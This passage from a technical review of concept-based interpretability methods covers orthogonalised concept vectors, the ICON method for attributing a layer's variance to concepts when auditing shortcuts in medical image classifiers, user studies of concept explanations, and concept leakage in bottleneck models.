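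Mixed vectors have a more visible effect when used for steering. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator that encodes a photograph as a vector and can generate a new photograph from an altered version of that vector. They fitted a "necktie" vector to these encodings and added it to them in increasing amounts. The people in the generated images gained neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses.

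The example illustrates how large such side effects can be. When a picture shows neither A nor B, a and b are both −1. A step of 2 along u + 0.6v inserts A by raising a from −1 to +1, but it also raises b by 1.2, from −1 to 0.2, past the midpoint between absent and present.

After the repair described below, steering with the necktie vector added neckties with much less change to the rest of the face, and the heatmaps contained much less negative evidence from the other concept. Both results rest on a small number of pictures. Erogullari and colleagues do not count how often steering changed an unwanted attribute. They measure side effects numerically only in a separate experiment on removing a concept, which uses artificial timestamps and white boxes.

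It is also unclear how much the vectors for face attributes should be separated, since some of those attributes belong together. For a clearer case, Erogullari and colleagues generated synthetic birds with a kit called FunnyBirds and gave 70% of the birds with a given beak a particular tail. The pairing is arbitrary, so there is no reason for a beak vector to include a tail, but the fitted vectors for the paired beaks and tails were still similar.

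### A penalty for overlapping vectors

The repair leaves the network unchanged and refits the vectors together, with a penalty on their overlap. Let C be a matrix with one concept vector per row, each of length 1. The product CCᵀ then contains the cosine of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. If all the vectors are orthogonal, it equals the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Erogullari and colleagues penalise the squared difference and add it to the pattern method's own loss:

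L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

For unit vectors, the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines, with each pair counted twice. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.88 contribute 2 × 0.88², or about 1.55. The weight α sets how much orthogonality matters relative to the original fit. At α = 0, each vector depends only on its own label, as before.

Setting a second weight, β, above 1 pushes a chosen pair apart more strongly, while setting it below 1 allows more overlap. Because the loss squares the weighted cosine, a pair with β = 100 counts 10,000 times as much as one with β = 1. Erogullari and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs with the highest correlations or cosines. This would select beard and moustache as readily as beard and necktie, so someone still has to decide which correlations are spurious.

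A low penalty does not show that the directions are meaningful, since random directions can also be orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues therefore monitor the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

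Training ordinary pattern vectors for 300 rounds made them almost or completely orthogonal in both networks and on both datasets. In most runs, the average AUROC rose, then declined slowly and settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by concept. On CelebA with VGG16, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC, "Young" lost the most and "Black Hair" changed the least. The male and female blocks each included some concepts that gained AUROC and some that lost it.

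Erogullari and colleagues also started from random vectors and tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became fully orthogonal and their average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At larger values, the AUROC fell sharply. The useful range is wide, so α does not need fine tuning, at least for this network and dataset.

The collapse at high α probably comes from the way the vectors are searched for rather than from orthogonality itself. In the 100-image example, the vectors that minimise the combined loss get closer to u and v as α grows. But a search that starts from random vectors can satisfy the penalty with almost any orthogonal set, and if α is very large, the penalty outweighs the part of the loss that would rotate this set towards the concepts. Starting from pattern vectors should reduce the risk, although Erogullari and colleagues warn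 that too large an α can overcorrect these too.

### Whether concept vectors should be orthogonal

The penalty pushes the two vectors of a pair apart equally. Symmetric orthogonalisation does the same in one step, turning both by the same angle until they are perpendicular. In the example, the fitted vectors lie 28 degrees apart, on either side of the diagonal u + v. Turning each outwards by 31 degrees gives exactly u and v.

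Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard textbook procedure, makes two vectors orthogonal by keeping one and changing the other. If it keeps A's vector, u + 0.6v, that vector remains 31 degrees off. Subtracting the shared part from B's vector leaves a multiple of v − 0.6u, which is also 31 degrees off, but on the other side, so the presence of A now lowers the score for B instead of raising it.

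The symmetric method recovers u and v exactly only if they are orthogonal and the network encodes A and B equally strongly. Suppose A has three times the effect of B, so that z = 3a·u + b·v. The fitted vectors are then 3u + 0.6v for A, which is 11 degrees off, and v + 1.8u for B, which is 61 degrees off. Symmetric orthogonalisation leaves both about 25 degrees off. B's vector improves, but A's gets worse, because the method doesn't account for which of the two was initially more accurate.

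Both methods also fail to recover the true directions if these are not orthogonal. Suppose the labels are balanced and the network encodes A along u and B along w, 60 degrees apart. The pattern method then returns u and w. Symmetric orthogonalisation turns each of these correct vectors 15 degrees away from its concept, and Gram-Schmidt turns w by 30 degrees. If the labels also correlate at 0.6, the fitted vectors start 22 degrees off, and symmetric orthogonalisation reduces the error to 15 degrees. Orthogonalising can therefore help even when the true directions are not orthogonal, if the original error is large enough.

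The premise is probably false for many concepts. The small networks in the previous section gave related words overlapping directions, and a face classifier may do the same with related facial features. Some of CelebA's labels also can't be orthogonal because their meanings are related. For example, a goatee is a beard, so adding "Goatee" should lower the score for "No Beard". CelebA also has labels for black, blond, brown and gray hair. Steering a picture from blond to black hair should remove the blond, and a negative cosine between the two vectors helps do that.

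Negative cosines between exclusive concepts can arise even if the network stores the concepts along orthogonal directions. If k colours are equally common and each object has exactly one, the pattern method compares each colour with the average of the others, and the cosine between any two colour vectors is −1/(k − 1). This gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues fitted their vectors with a classifier instead, and they also found weaker negative cosines in the version of Elements with six colours than in the one with three. A penalty that drives these cosines to zero removes the information that an object can have only one colour.

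### Whether AUROC can detect the error

In the noise-free example, the mixed vector u + 0.6v gives images with A a score of 1.6 or 0.4, depending on whether they also show B. Images without A score −0.4 or −1.6. Every image with A scores higher than every image without it, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for the correct vector u.

Noise makes the check worse. The next table shows the AUROC for A on three sets of images, with the same noise added as before.

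| Vector for A | Labels correlated at 0.6 | Labels balanced | Only images with exactly one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (correct) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| u + 0.6v (mixed) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

On images with the original correlation, the mixed vector does slightly better than the correct one, because B provides evidence about A. The error shows up only on images where the correlation is weaker or reversed. AUROC measured on correlated data can therefore be higher for a vector with the error that the penalty is meant to correct.

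The comparison by Pahde and colleagues confirms that better separation doesn't guarantee a more accurate direction in real networks, since classifier weights had the higher AUROC but the less accurate direction. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how much of a probe's success can come from correlated features alone. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, in the network ResNet50. For each object, they collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, such as an empty pasture for "horse". They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors was 0.62.

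Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of their test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for pattern vectors, close to the 50% from guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. But accuracy fell only from 63% to 59% for vectors fitted to the object's outline, so the altered images still contained usable information about the objects.

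The same experiments suggest that overlap between vectors does not predict accuracy well. The outline-based vectors of different objects had an average cosine of 0.34, higher than for ordinary probes, yet they were the most accurate on the new backgrounds. A variant that ignores an object's position reduced the average cosine to 0.06, but accuracy on the new backgrounds rose only from 59% to 61%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also doubt that an orthogonality penalty would help much unless it covers many concepts at once. In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are already nearly orthogonal, so the penalty rules out few wrong vectors.

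These results make the changes in AUROC on CelebA hard to interpret. Erogullari and colleagues describe concepts whose AUROC falls as losing some distinctiveness and those whose AUROC rises as becoming clearer. But the AUROC for "Young" may have fallen because the vector no longer includes attributes that usually accompany youth, in which case it now represents youth more accurately. Or the vector may have moved away from the true direction for youth. Testing it on photographs in which youth and those attributes do not occur together, or on pairs of generated faces that differ only in age, could distinguish the two explanations.

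## A microscope artefact in skin-cancer images: importance given to concepts the model never used

Photographs of moles and melanomas often contain things unrelated to the disease, such as a surgeon's ink marks, a ruler, a plaster or the dark rim of a microscope lens. If one of these artefacts appears more often in photographs of melanomas, a classifier can learn it as a shortcut. An audit has to establish whether the classifier relies on the artefact.

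Rane and colleagues argue that the usual methods test something easier, whether a probe can decode the artefact from a layer. Decoding it doesn't show that the network relies on it, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment with artificial strings in which a probe recovered a property well above chance, although the property was random noise irrelevant to the network's task. A probe can also succeed by detecting only what accompanies the concept, as with the horses and pastures above. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also raises this problem.

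The 100-image example shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose a layer encodes only A, so that z = a·u. The labels for A and B agree in 80 of the 100 images, so a probe can read B from this layer with 80% accuracy. A regression on b alone explains 36% of the layer's variance (R² = 0.6² = 0.36). But if the regression already includes a, adding b explains nothing more.

The 36% is B's marginal importance, which ignores every other concept. The zero is its conditional importance, which counts only what B adds once the other concepts are known. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) makes the same distinction with two statistical tests, one for whether a model's predictions are independent of a concept and one for whether they are independent of it given all the other concepts. The marginal figure correctly describes the auditing images, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence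 that the network uses B.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, analyses all the concepts together. It needs a trained network, a set of auditing images, and labels for every concept and for the outcome, here the diagnosis. Including the diagnosis matters because ICON could otherwise attribute the importance of melanoma to an artefact that merely accompanies it.

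ICON first rescales every label and every activation in the layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then uses partial least squares to find two weighted sums, one of the activations and one of the labels, with the largest possible covariance across the images. Each weight vector has length 1. ICON subtracts what this pair of sums accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, so each new component is orthogonal to the earlier ones. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.

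In the example, the labels for A and B have covariances of 1 and 0.6 with the layer. The first component weights them in that proportion, giving squared weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and leaves nothing for a second component. Splitting the credit in proportion to the squared weights would still give B about a quarter. ICON therefore uses the weights only to rank the labels. Starting with the highest-ranked, it adds the labels one at a time to a regression that predicts the component's activations, and credits each label with the extra variance it explains. A enters first and explains all the variance, so B gets no credit.

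Adding up a concept's credit over all components gives its share of the layer's variance:

Imp(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

Here H is the layer, ΔSSᵢₖ is the extra variance that concept k explains in component i, and ‖γᵢ‖² converts the variance of that component into variance of the layer. The shares of all the labels, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to 1.

The remainder may mean that the list of concepts is inadequate. If the auditor has labels for B but not for A, ICON gives B 36%, as the marginal regression does, and reports the other 64% as unexplained. Like the joint regression on both labels, ICON can correct only for labelled concepts. The remainder also includes any concept that the layer encodes non-linearly, and ICON cannot distinguish this from a missing label.

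Because the shares add up to 1 in every layer, an auditor can track a concept's share from layer to layer. If a concept has a large share in early layers and none near the output, it was visible in the image but the network discarded it. A concept that keeps its share up to the output may be a shortcut.

### Who gets the shared credit

When two concepts correlate, the data do not determine which one should get credit for the variance they share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a convention, chosen to reduce false alarms. Other conventions give very different answers. The table applies five of them to a class score s, with the labels for A and B again correlated at 0.6. Each cell gives the credit for A, then for B.

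| Rule | s = a | s = a + 0.5b | s = a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 100%, 36% | 91%, 65% | 80%, 80% |
| Partial R² | 64%, 0% | 35%, 9% | 20%, 20% |
| Shapley | 82%, 18% | 63%, 37% | 50%, 50% |
| ICON's sequential rule | 100%, 0% | 91%, 9% | 80%, 20% or the reverse |
| Proportional | 100%, 0% | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

Marginal R² counts shared variance twice, while partial R², the drop in R² when one concept is removed from the full regression, leaves it out. Partial R² therefore reliably avoids crediting concepts the model never used, but it is poor at detecting a shortcut that has a near-duplicate in the concept list. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the extreme case of an output that is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Removing either input doesn't lower R², so both have a partial R² of zero.

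The Shapley rule comes from game theory. It adds the concepts to the regression in every possible order and averages the extra variance that each explains. The credits add up to the total explained variance, but an unused concept gets some of the credit. Cho and Joseph show that when an output depends on one input alone, a second input that correlates with it at ρ gets a share of ρ²/2, which is the 18% in the table. In another example, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 gets about 20% of the credit because it correlates at 0.9 with an input whose coefficient is 1. Correlation can also reverse a ranking. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes a simulation in which a standard importance score for random forests, which average many decision trees, ranked pure noise above the real signals when some inputs were more strongly correlated than others.

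*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) discusses the requirement that an input with a coefficient of zero should get zero importance, which rules out the Shapley result. ICON's rule meets this requirement in the first column of the table. In the last column, A and B affect the score equally, but the rule gives 80% of the importance to whichever enters first, and chance differences in the auditing images decide which one that is. This problem grows with the correlation. If the labels correlate at 0.95 and B has half the effect of A, B gets about 1%, so an auditor could easily dismiss it even though the network uses it.

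The proportional rule gives no credit to an unused concept and equal credit to equal causes. With two concepts, it divides the total credit in proportion to their partial R². It looks like the better convention for this example, but Rane and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. However, a full calculation for p concepts needs 2ᵖ regressions, or about a billion for 30 concepts, so Cho and Joseph first discard inputs that seem to have no effect. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) also notes that in linear regression the rule's estimates have wide confidence intervals when the inputs correlate.

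A concept with a coefficient of zero may still deserve credit. Suppose a person's sex influences their body mass index (BMI), and a network responds only to BMI. Conditional importance assigns no importance to sex, but someone who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently needs to know about the link between sex and BMI. *The Importance of Variable Importance* argues that the Shapley rule suits questions about all causes, including indirect ones, while the proportional rule suits questions about direct predictors. The purpose of an audit for shortcuts is usually to find which property the network responds to, so conditional importance is the better starting point.

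### A simulation with known causes

The true importance of each concept in a real network is unknown, so Rane and colleagues began with a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts and let only 15 of them influence the images. Of the other 85 concepts, 60 correlated with one of those 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, 22 correlated with nothing, and three affected only the outcome the network had to predict. A concept's true importance is the share of a layer's variance that comes from varying that concept in the simulator.

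They trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They rescaled every method's scores to add up to 1 and measured error as the fraction of that total assigned to the wrong concepts. In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. As an irrelevant concept's correlation with a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, its false importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON.

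Partial R² did not give correlated concepts more false importance either, as the calculation above predicts. It was less accurate than ICON mainly because regressions on wide layers are noisy when there are few images. At the output, which is a single number, its error was slightly lower than ICON's (0.14 against 0.15). In the layer before, it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy ICON had with 250. Much of ICON's advantage over partial R² is therefore that it needs less data, which matters in medicine, where only a few hundred labelled scans may be available. In the same layer, ICON's error also stayed near 0.20 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while the errors of the alternatives rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

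The simulation favours ICON's rule for dividing credit. Its 15 real causes vary independently, so no two correlated concepts both influence the network, and giving all the shared credit to the stronger concept is the right choice. The simulation doesn't test the case in the last column of the table, where both concepts matter. The comparison with probes and concept vectors is also somewhat unfair, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because those methods' scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

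### The microscope rim and the timestamp

The skin-cancer experiment used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs. Rane and colleagues removed the 795 photographs with a natural microscope rim, then trained ten classifiers, each with an artificial rim pasted into a different percentage of the melanoma photographs, from 0% to 90%. To measure how much each classifier relied on the rim, they compared its accuracy on test photographs with and without pasted rims. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points for the classifier trained with rims in 10% of the melanoma photographs to 7.0 points for the one trained with rims in 90%.

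At the output, ICON's score for the rim rose with this reliance, from about 0% to 43% of the credit divided among nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. The rim had a visible share in the early layers of both the clean classifier and the one trained with 40%, since it was in the photographs. Only the second classifier still gave it a large share near the output, which is the difference the method is designed to show.

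The test for false alarms, described at the start, uses the clean classifier, in which a probe assigned the rim up to 12% of the importance. The correlation between rim and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across the nine sets of auditing photographs, but ICON's score for the rim stayed below 1% in the last two layers for every set.

Another test added a timestamp, absent from the training data of every classifier, mainly to photographs that already had a rim. The audited classifier did rely on the rim. As the correlation between the two artefacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while the probe's score rose. TCAV scores based on pattern vectors stayed at about 9%, and those based on classifier weights varied between 0.5% and 11% from one set of photographs to the next.

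These results show that ICON avoids false alarms that other methods raise, but its rule made success likely in both tests because the artefact was always the weaker of two correlated labels, and the weaker label gets no shared credit. A harder case is a classifier that has learned to use the rim, audited on photographs where rim and melanoma nearly coincide. "Melanoma" could then get the credit, and the audit would miss a real shortcut. The sensitivity test did not cover this case, because it kept the correlation at 0.30 throughout. Auditors who can choose their photographs would benefit from keeping artefact and diagnosis only weakly correlated.

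The 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. At the output, they left 55% unexplained in the clean classifier and 42% in the one trained with 40% rims. Since the unexplained share was larger in the classifier without the shortcut, a large share is poor evidence that a shortcut is missing from the list, though a small one would be more informative.

### Two brain-scan models

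Rane and colleagues then audited two networks without knowing what shortcuts, if any, they had learned. Both audits used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 30 concepts ranging from income to the position of the scanner table.

One network was trained to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, and was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, which correlates with binge drinking at 0.23 in these data. Binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more. The probe also gave high scores to binge drinking, BMI and past addiction, so an auditor could have concluded that the network had detected signs of alcohol use in the brain. When Rane and colleagues trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two thirds of the advantage over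 guessing had depended on that correlation. This result supports ICON's attribution, though it doesn't identify which anatomical difference between men and women the first network used.

The other network predicted a person's age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the network's output to age and less than 1% to all other concepts together, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex, reaction time, income and blood pressure. The mistake with employment arises because retired people are older, so a probe on any network that predicts age well can also predict who has retired.

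Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and checked them in two other ways. First, they selected people so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and measured whether the network's error increased. For the six concepts where this was possible, the average change was at most 0.07 years and never statistically significant. Employment status could not be tested this way because the youngest groups contained no retired people. Second, they predicted both the network's output and each concept from age and the other seven concepts, and tested whether the remaining errors were correlated. They found a correlation for the date of the scan, reaction time and alcohol use, which were ICON's top three after age, but none for employment status, sex or income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

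The agreement is encouraging but less exact than it looks. The probe's list also included reaction time. Blood pressure, which both methods listed, narrowly missed the threshold for significance (0.0065 against 0.0063). ICON's scores for its second to fifth concepts all round to 0.1%, so their order means little. The second check also holds age fixed, as ICON does, so some agreement is to be expected. The retraining and the changes in prediction error are more independent evidence. ICON's developers ran all of the tests and built the simulator, and they advise confirming whatever ICON flags with a targeted test. Suppressing a confirmed shortcut is a separate task with its own drawbacks.

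### What readers conclude from a list of concepts

A list of concepts is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on an artefact. Participants saw TCAV scores, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions, and half received a warning about possible artefacts.

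Without the warning, people gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the explanations, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead people to reject it. With the warning, only the group that saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. The warning also lowered that group's rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3, so part of the effect may be general suspicion. In a separate analysis of X-ray classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could reveal that a classifier had learned to use a hospital tag when they tested for the tag specifically. The scores of the ordinary medical concepts did not differ detectably between a sound classifier and a faulty one, so they give little sign of the fault to someone who hasn't tested for the artefact.

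In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell apart two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and body shape correlate with the kind of animal too. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Those who saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network were right 32% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output were right 81% of the time.

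The wrong answers were systematic. Only 19% of the participants who saw concepts recognised that the background was irrelevant. The concepts were shown as highlighted regions that often covered the whole animal, so participants could not separate its colour from its shape or legs. Many participants in all groups also expected a relevant attribute to match the answer in every picture. Most of them missed the colour bias, which held only on average. This is some evidence that people misjudge imperfect correlations, but these concepts had no names, and a labelled list might be easier to read.

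Long lists of concepts are also harder for people to use. In a study with 125 people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. Concept explanations did little to help them predict which of four answers the network would give. They were right 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 60% with example pictures. Most participants preferred lists of 8 to 32 concepts. ICON's developers recommend supplying every labelled concept available, which would overwhelm a reader if each got a substantial score. ICON tends to give most of them scores near zero, which makes its explanations easier to read even where the division of credit is debatable.

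Two smaller studies, *ConEx* (2026) with 58 participants and *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) with 72, tested whether people can recognise and name individual concepts. None of the five studies varied how strongly the listed concepts correlate, or tested whether readers can tell a concept the network uses from one that only occurs alongside it. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a doctor who sees a score of 12% for a microscope rim would conclude that the network uses the rim as a shortcut, or whether ICON's score of less than 1% would reassure the doctor. Rane and colleagues call ICON's short explanations "actionable", but they tested them on networks, not on readers.

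## Shapes and birds: concept predictors that rely on a neighbouring concept

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a photograph of a bird and gave the edited image to a network trained to predict 112 attributes of birds. The network still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and "all-purpose" in shape. When they removed the whole head, two of the three scores stayed high.

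This network is a concept predictor, the first half of a concept bottleneck model. It was trained on images from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Unlike the networks in the previous two sections, a concept predictor learns each concept from labels. Its score for a bill can still depend on a neighbouring concept instead of the bill, because training only adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and detecting the neighbouring concept can be enough for that.

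High accuracy can't rule out that a predictor relies on a neighbouring concept if the test images have the same correlations as the training images. The same is true of a concept vector's AUROC. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each appear in half the images and their labels correlate at r. A network that detects only A and gives B the same score is right about B in (1 + r)/2 of the images. When r = 0.9, its accuracy on B is 95%, although it is wrong about B in every image that shows only one of the two.

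Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that a predictor can also rely on several weaker neighbours instead of the target concept. Suppose each of s known concepts takes a certain value in at least a fraction β of images, and that this value predicts the target concept with an error of at most α. They show that a predictor can then ignore the target and keep its error below α + (1 − β)ˢ. With five concepts, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, this bound is about 8%. The (1 − β)ˢ term assumes that the concepts are independent, so concepts that mostly occur together would help less.

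### Six shapes

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues rendered scenes with two to four solids from a set of six: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). Size, colour and material varied at random. They generated 10,000 images for each dataset, trained a network to predict which shapes were present, and tested it on images without the correlation.

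Heidemann and colleagues first varied the correlation between torus and icosphere. Accuracy for the torus did not change, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and it fell earlier when they trained on only part of the data. At 0.9, about 500 images in 10,000 show just one of the two shapes, and a fifth of the dataset has only about 100 such images. The researchers think this shortage explains the earlier drop. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probes already got worse at a correlation of 0.5, so neither number is a safe limit for other data.

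They then made each of the 15 possible pairs occur together without exception. The table shows five of the results.

| Pair with a correlation of 1 | Accuracy for the pair | Lowest accuracy among the other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Torus, icosphere | 99.5%, 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cone, cube | 99.8%, 45.1% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
| Torus, cube | 100.0%, 44.0% | Cylinder, 77.2% |
| Torus, cone | 77.5%, 67.2% | Cube, 99.2% |
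| Sphere, cube | 78.4%, 66.1% | Cylinder, 97.6% |

An accuracy of 43% is worse than guessing, probably because of how shapes are combined in the images. If each test image contains two, three or four different shapes drawn at random, any two given shapes are either both present or both absent in 44% of images. A network that predicts an icosphere when a torus is present, and not otherwise, is right about the icosphere in exactly those images.

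The two accuracies in a pair also have nearly the same sum, between 143% and 146%, in all 15 datasets. When two labels never differ in training, the network learns to give both outputs the same value. Both can be right on the 44% of test images that contain both shapes or neither, but exactly one is right on an image with one shape. The expected sum is therefore 144%. Heidemann and colleagues report that the network either learns one shape properly or learns both only partly. The sums suggest that in both cases it learns a single detector and uses it for both outputs.

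Cylinder predictions get worse when cubes always accompany cones or tori, although the cylinder label correlates with no other label. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share visual features. A network that doesn't need to detect cubes may never learn those features, and then it can't use them to detect cylinders. An audit that checks only the strongly correlated concepts would miss this problem.

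### Three diagnostics

Uncorrelated test sets are unavailable for most real data, so Heidemann and colleagues propose three other checks. They tried these checks on a network trained with half the data at a correlation of 0.89. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images, which had the same correlation, showed no problem, but all three checks indicated that it had not learned the icosphere properly.

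Concept removal, the check used on the bird's bill, involves erasing a concept from the images in which the network correctly detects it and counting how often the prediction changes to "absent". Rendered scenes are easy to produce again without one object, but photographs usually need editing by hand. An edited photograph may also look unlike anything in the training data, which can make the network's response hard to interpret.

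The pointing game uses a heatmap of the pixels that influence a concept's score. It counts a hit if the most influential pixel lies on the concept. The method requires an outline of the concept in every test image, and Heidemann and colleagues advise caution because such heatmaps are not always reliable.

The accuracy comparison needs only labels. It compares how well the network detects a concept in images that show both concepts or neither with how well it does so in images that show just one. A large gap suggests that the network relies on one concept to detect the other. On CUB, the gap was largest for pairs with correlations near 1 or −1. However, strongly correlated concepts, for which the check matters most, are also the hardest to check because they seldom occur apart. Heidemann and colleagues also used 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs, for which they defined 43 concepts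 such as colours, shapes and digits. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough images for the comparison.

The checks can also disagree, as they did for the digits 1 and 2, which correlate at 0.64 in the traffic signs. Accuracy for "2" was lower on signs with just one of the digits, as if the network inferred the 2 from the 1. But erasing the 1 barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features are involved, since neither digit seemed to matter in some of the networks they trained.

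The accuracy comparison has another weakness on CUB. In the version of the dataset that bottleneck models normally use, all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels. A network that identifies the species and predicts its attributes from that is as accurate on species with one of two attributes as on species with both. It would pass the accuracy comparison without detecting either attribute in the photograph, and only removal or the pointing game could reveal this.

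### Separate networks and heavier losses

Heidemann and colleagues tested two remedies on the shapes. One was to train a separate network for each concept, which prevented most of the loss of accuracy for shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes always accompanied cones, for example, separate networks raised accuracy for cylinders by 18.3 percentage points to 99.0%. They did not help with the pair itself. When torus and icosphere always occurred together, accuracy for the icosphere changed by only −0.4 points, because the training images still never showed one shape without the other.

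The other remedy gives more weight in the training loss to images that show only one of the two concepts.

| Shape (partner) | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube (cone) | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube (cone) | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

If both labels are balanced, a weight of (1 + r)/(1 − r) makes them uncorrelated in the loss. This weight is about 16 at a correlation of 0.88 and 32 at 0.94, more than the weights in the table. Very large weights may not help much, because they make training depend on a few images. At 0.94, only 3% of the images show one shape without the other, and at a correlation of 1 there are no such images to reweight. Heidemann and colleagues also appear to have picked the best weights using the uncorrelated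 test images, which are rarely available in practice.

Real datasets have more than one strongly correlated pair of concepts. CUB has at least 119 pairs with a correlation above 0.6, and an image that separates one pair may strengthen the correlation in another. Creating data with independent concepts can leave some classes with few examples. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) introduces pictures of playing cards in which the cards are the concepts and the poker hand is the class. Drawing the cards at random removes the correlations between them, but most of the pictures then show the lowest hand and only 20 show a straight flush.

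Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested concept predictors on more realistic pictures. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of known species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94% of the time. Two standard bottleneck models, which were about 96% accurate on the corresponding CUB attributes, detected it in only 34% and 41% of the pictures. In almost half of the pictures, they still reported the attribute that the edit had removed.

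Bader and colleagues also tested the remedy of using a separate network for each concept. These networks detected the new attribute in 0.39% of pictures and never detected the removed one, so they apparently predicted "absent" almost every time. The test therefore cannot show whether separate networks look at the right part of the bird, but it does show that a remedy that worked on six rendered shapes can fail completely on birds.

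### Whether a score depends on the right part of the image

The edited bird example shows a failure of what Raman and colleagues call locality, which requires a concept's score to depend only on the part of the image that shows the concept. They distinguish locality from leakage, which is extra information about the answer that a concept's score can contain. A concept's local region is the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. To test locality, they search for the change outside this region that alters the score most, compare images that share the concept but differ in other ways, and mask either the concept's own region or another concept's.

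They ran the search for the most disruptive change on small synthetic images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so there is no correlation between shapes for the network to learn. Even so, changes outside the region shifted scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. A predictor can therefore be sensitive to the wrong pixels even when the concepts are independent.

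This search is a severe test, because it can use pixel values that no ordinary image contains. Under masking, the seven-layer network appears to rely less on neighbouring concepts. The table shows the average change in a concept's score when the mask covers that concept or a different one. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and the probabilistic model also represents uncertainty about that vector.

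| Images | Model | Mask on the concept | Mask on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Triangles and squares | Probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
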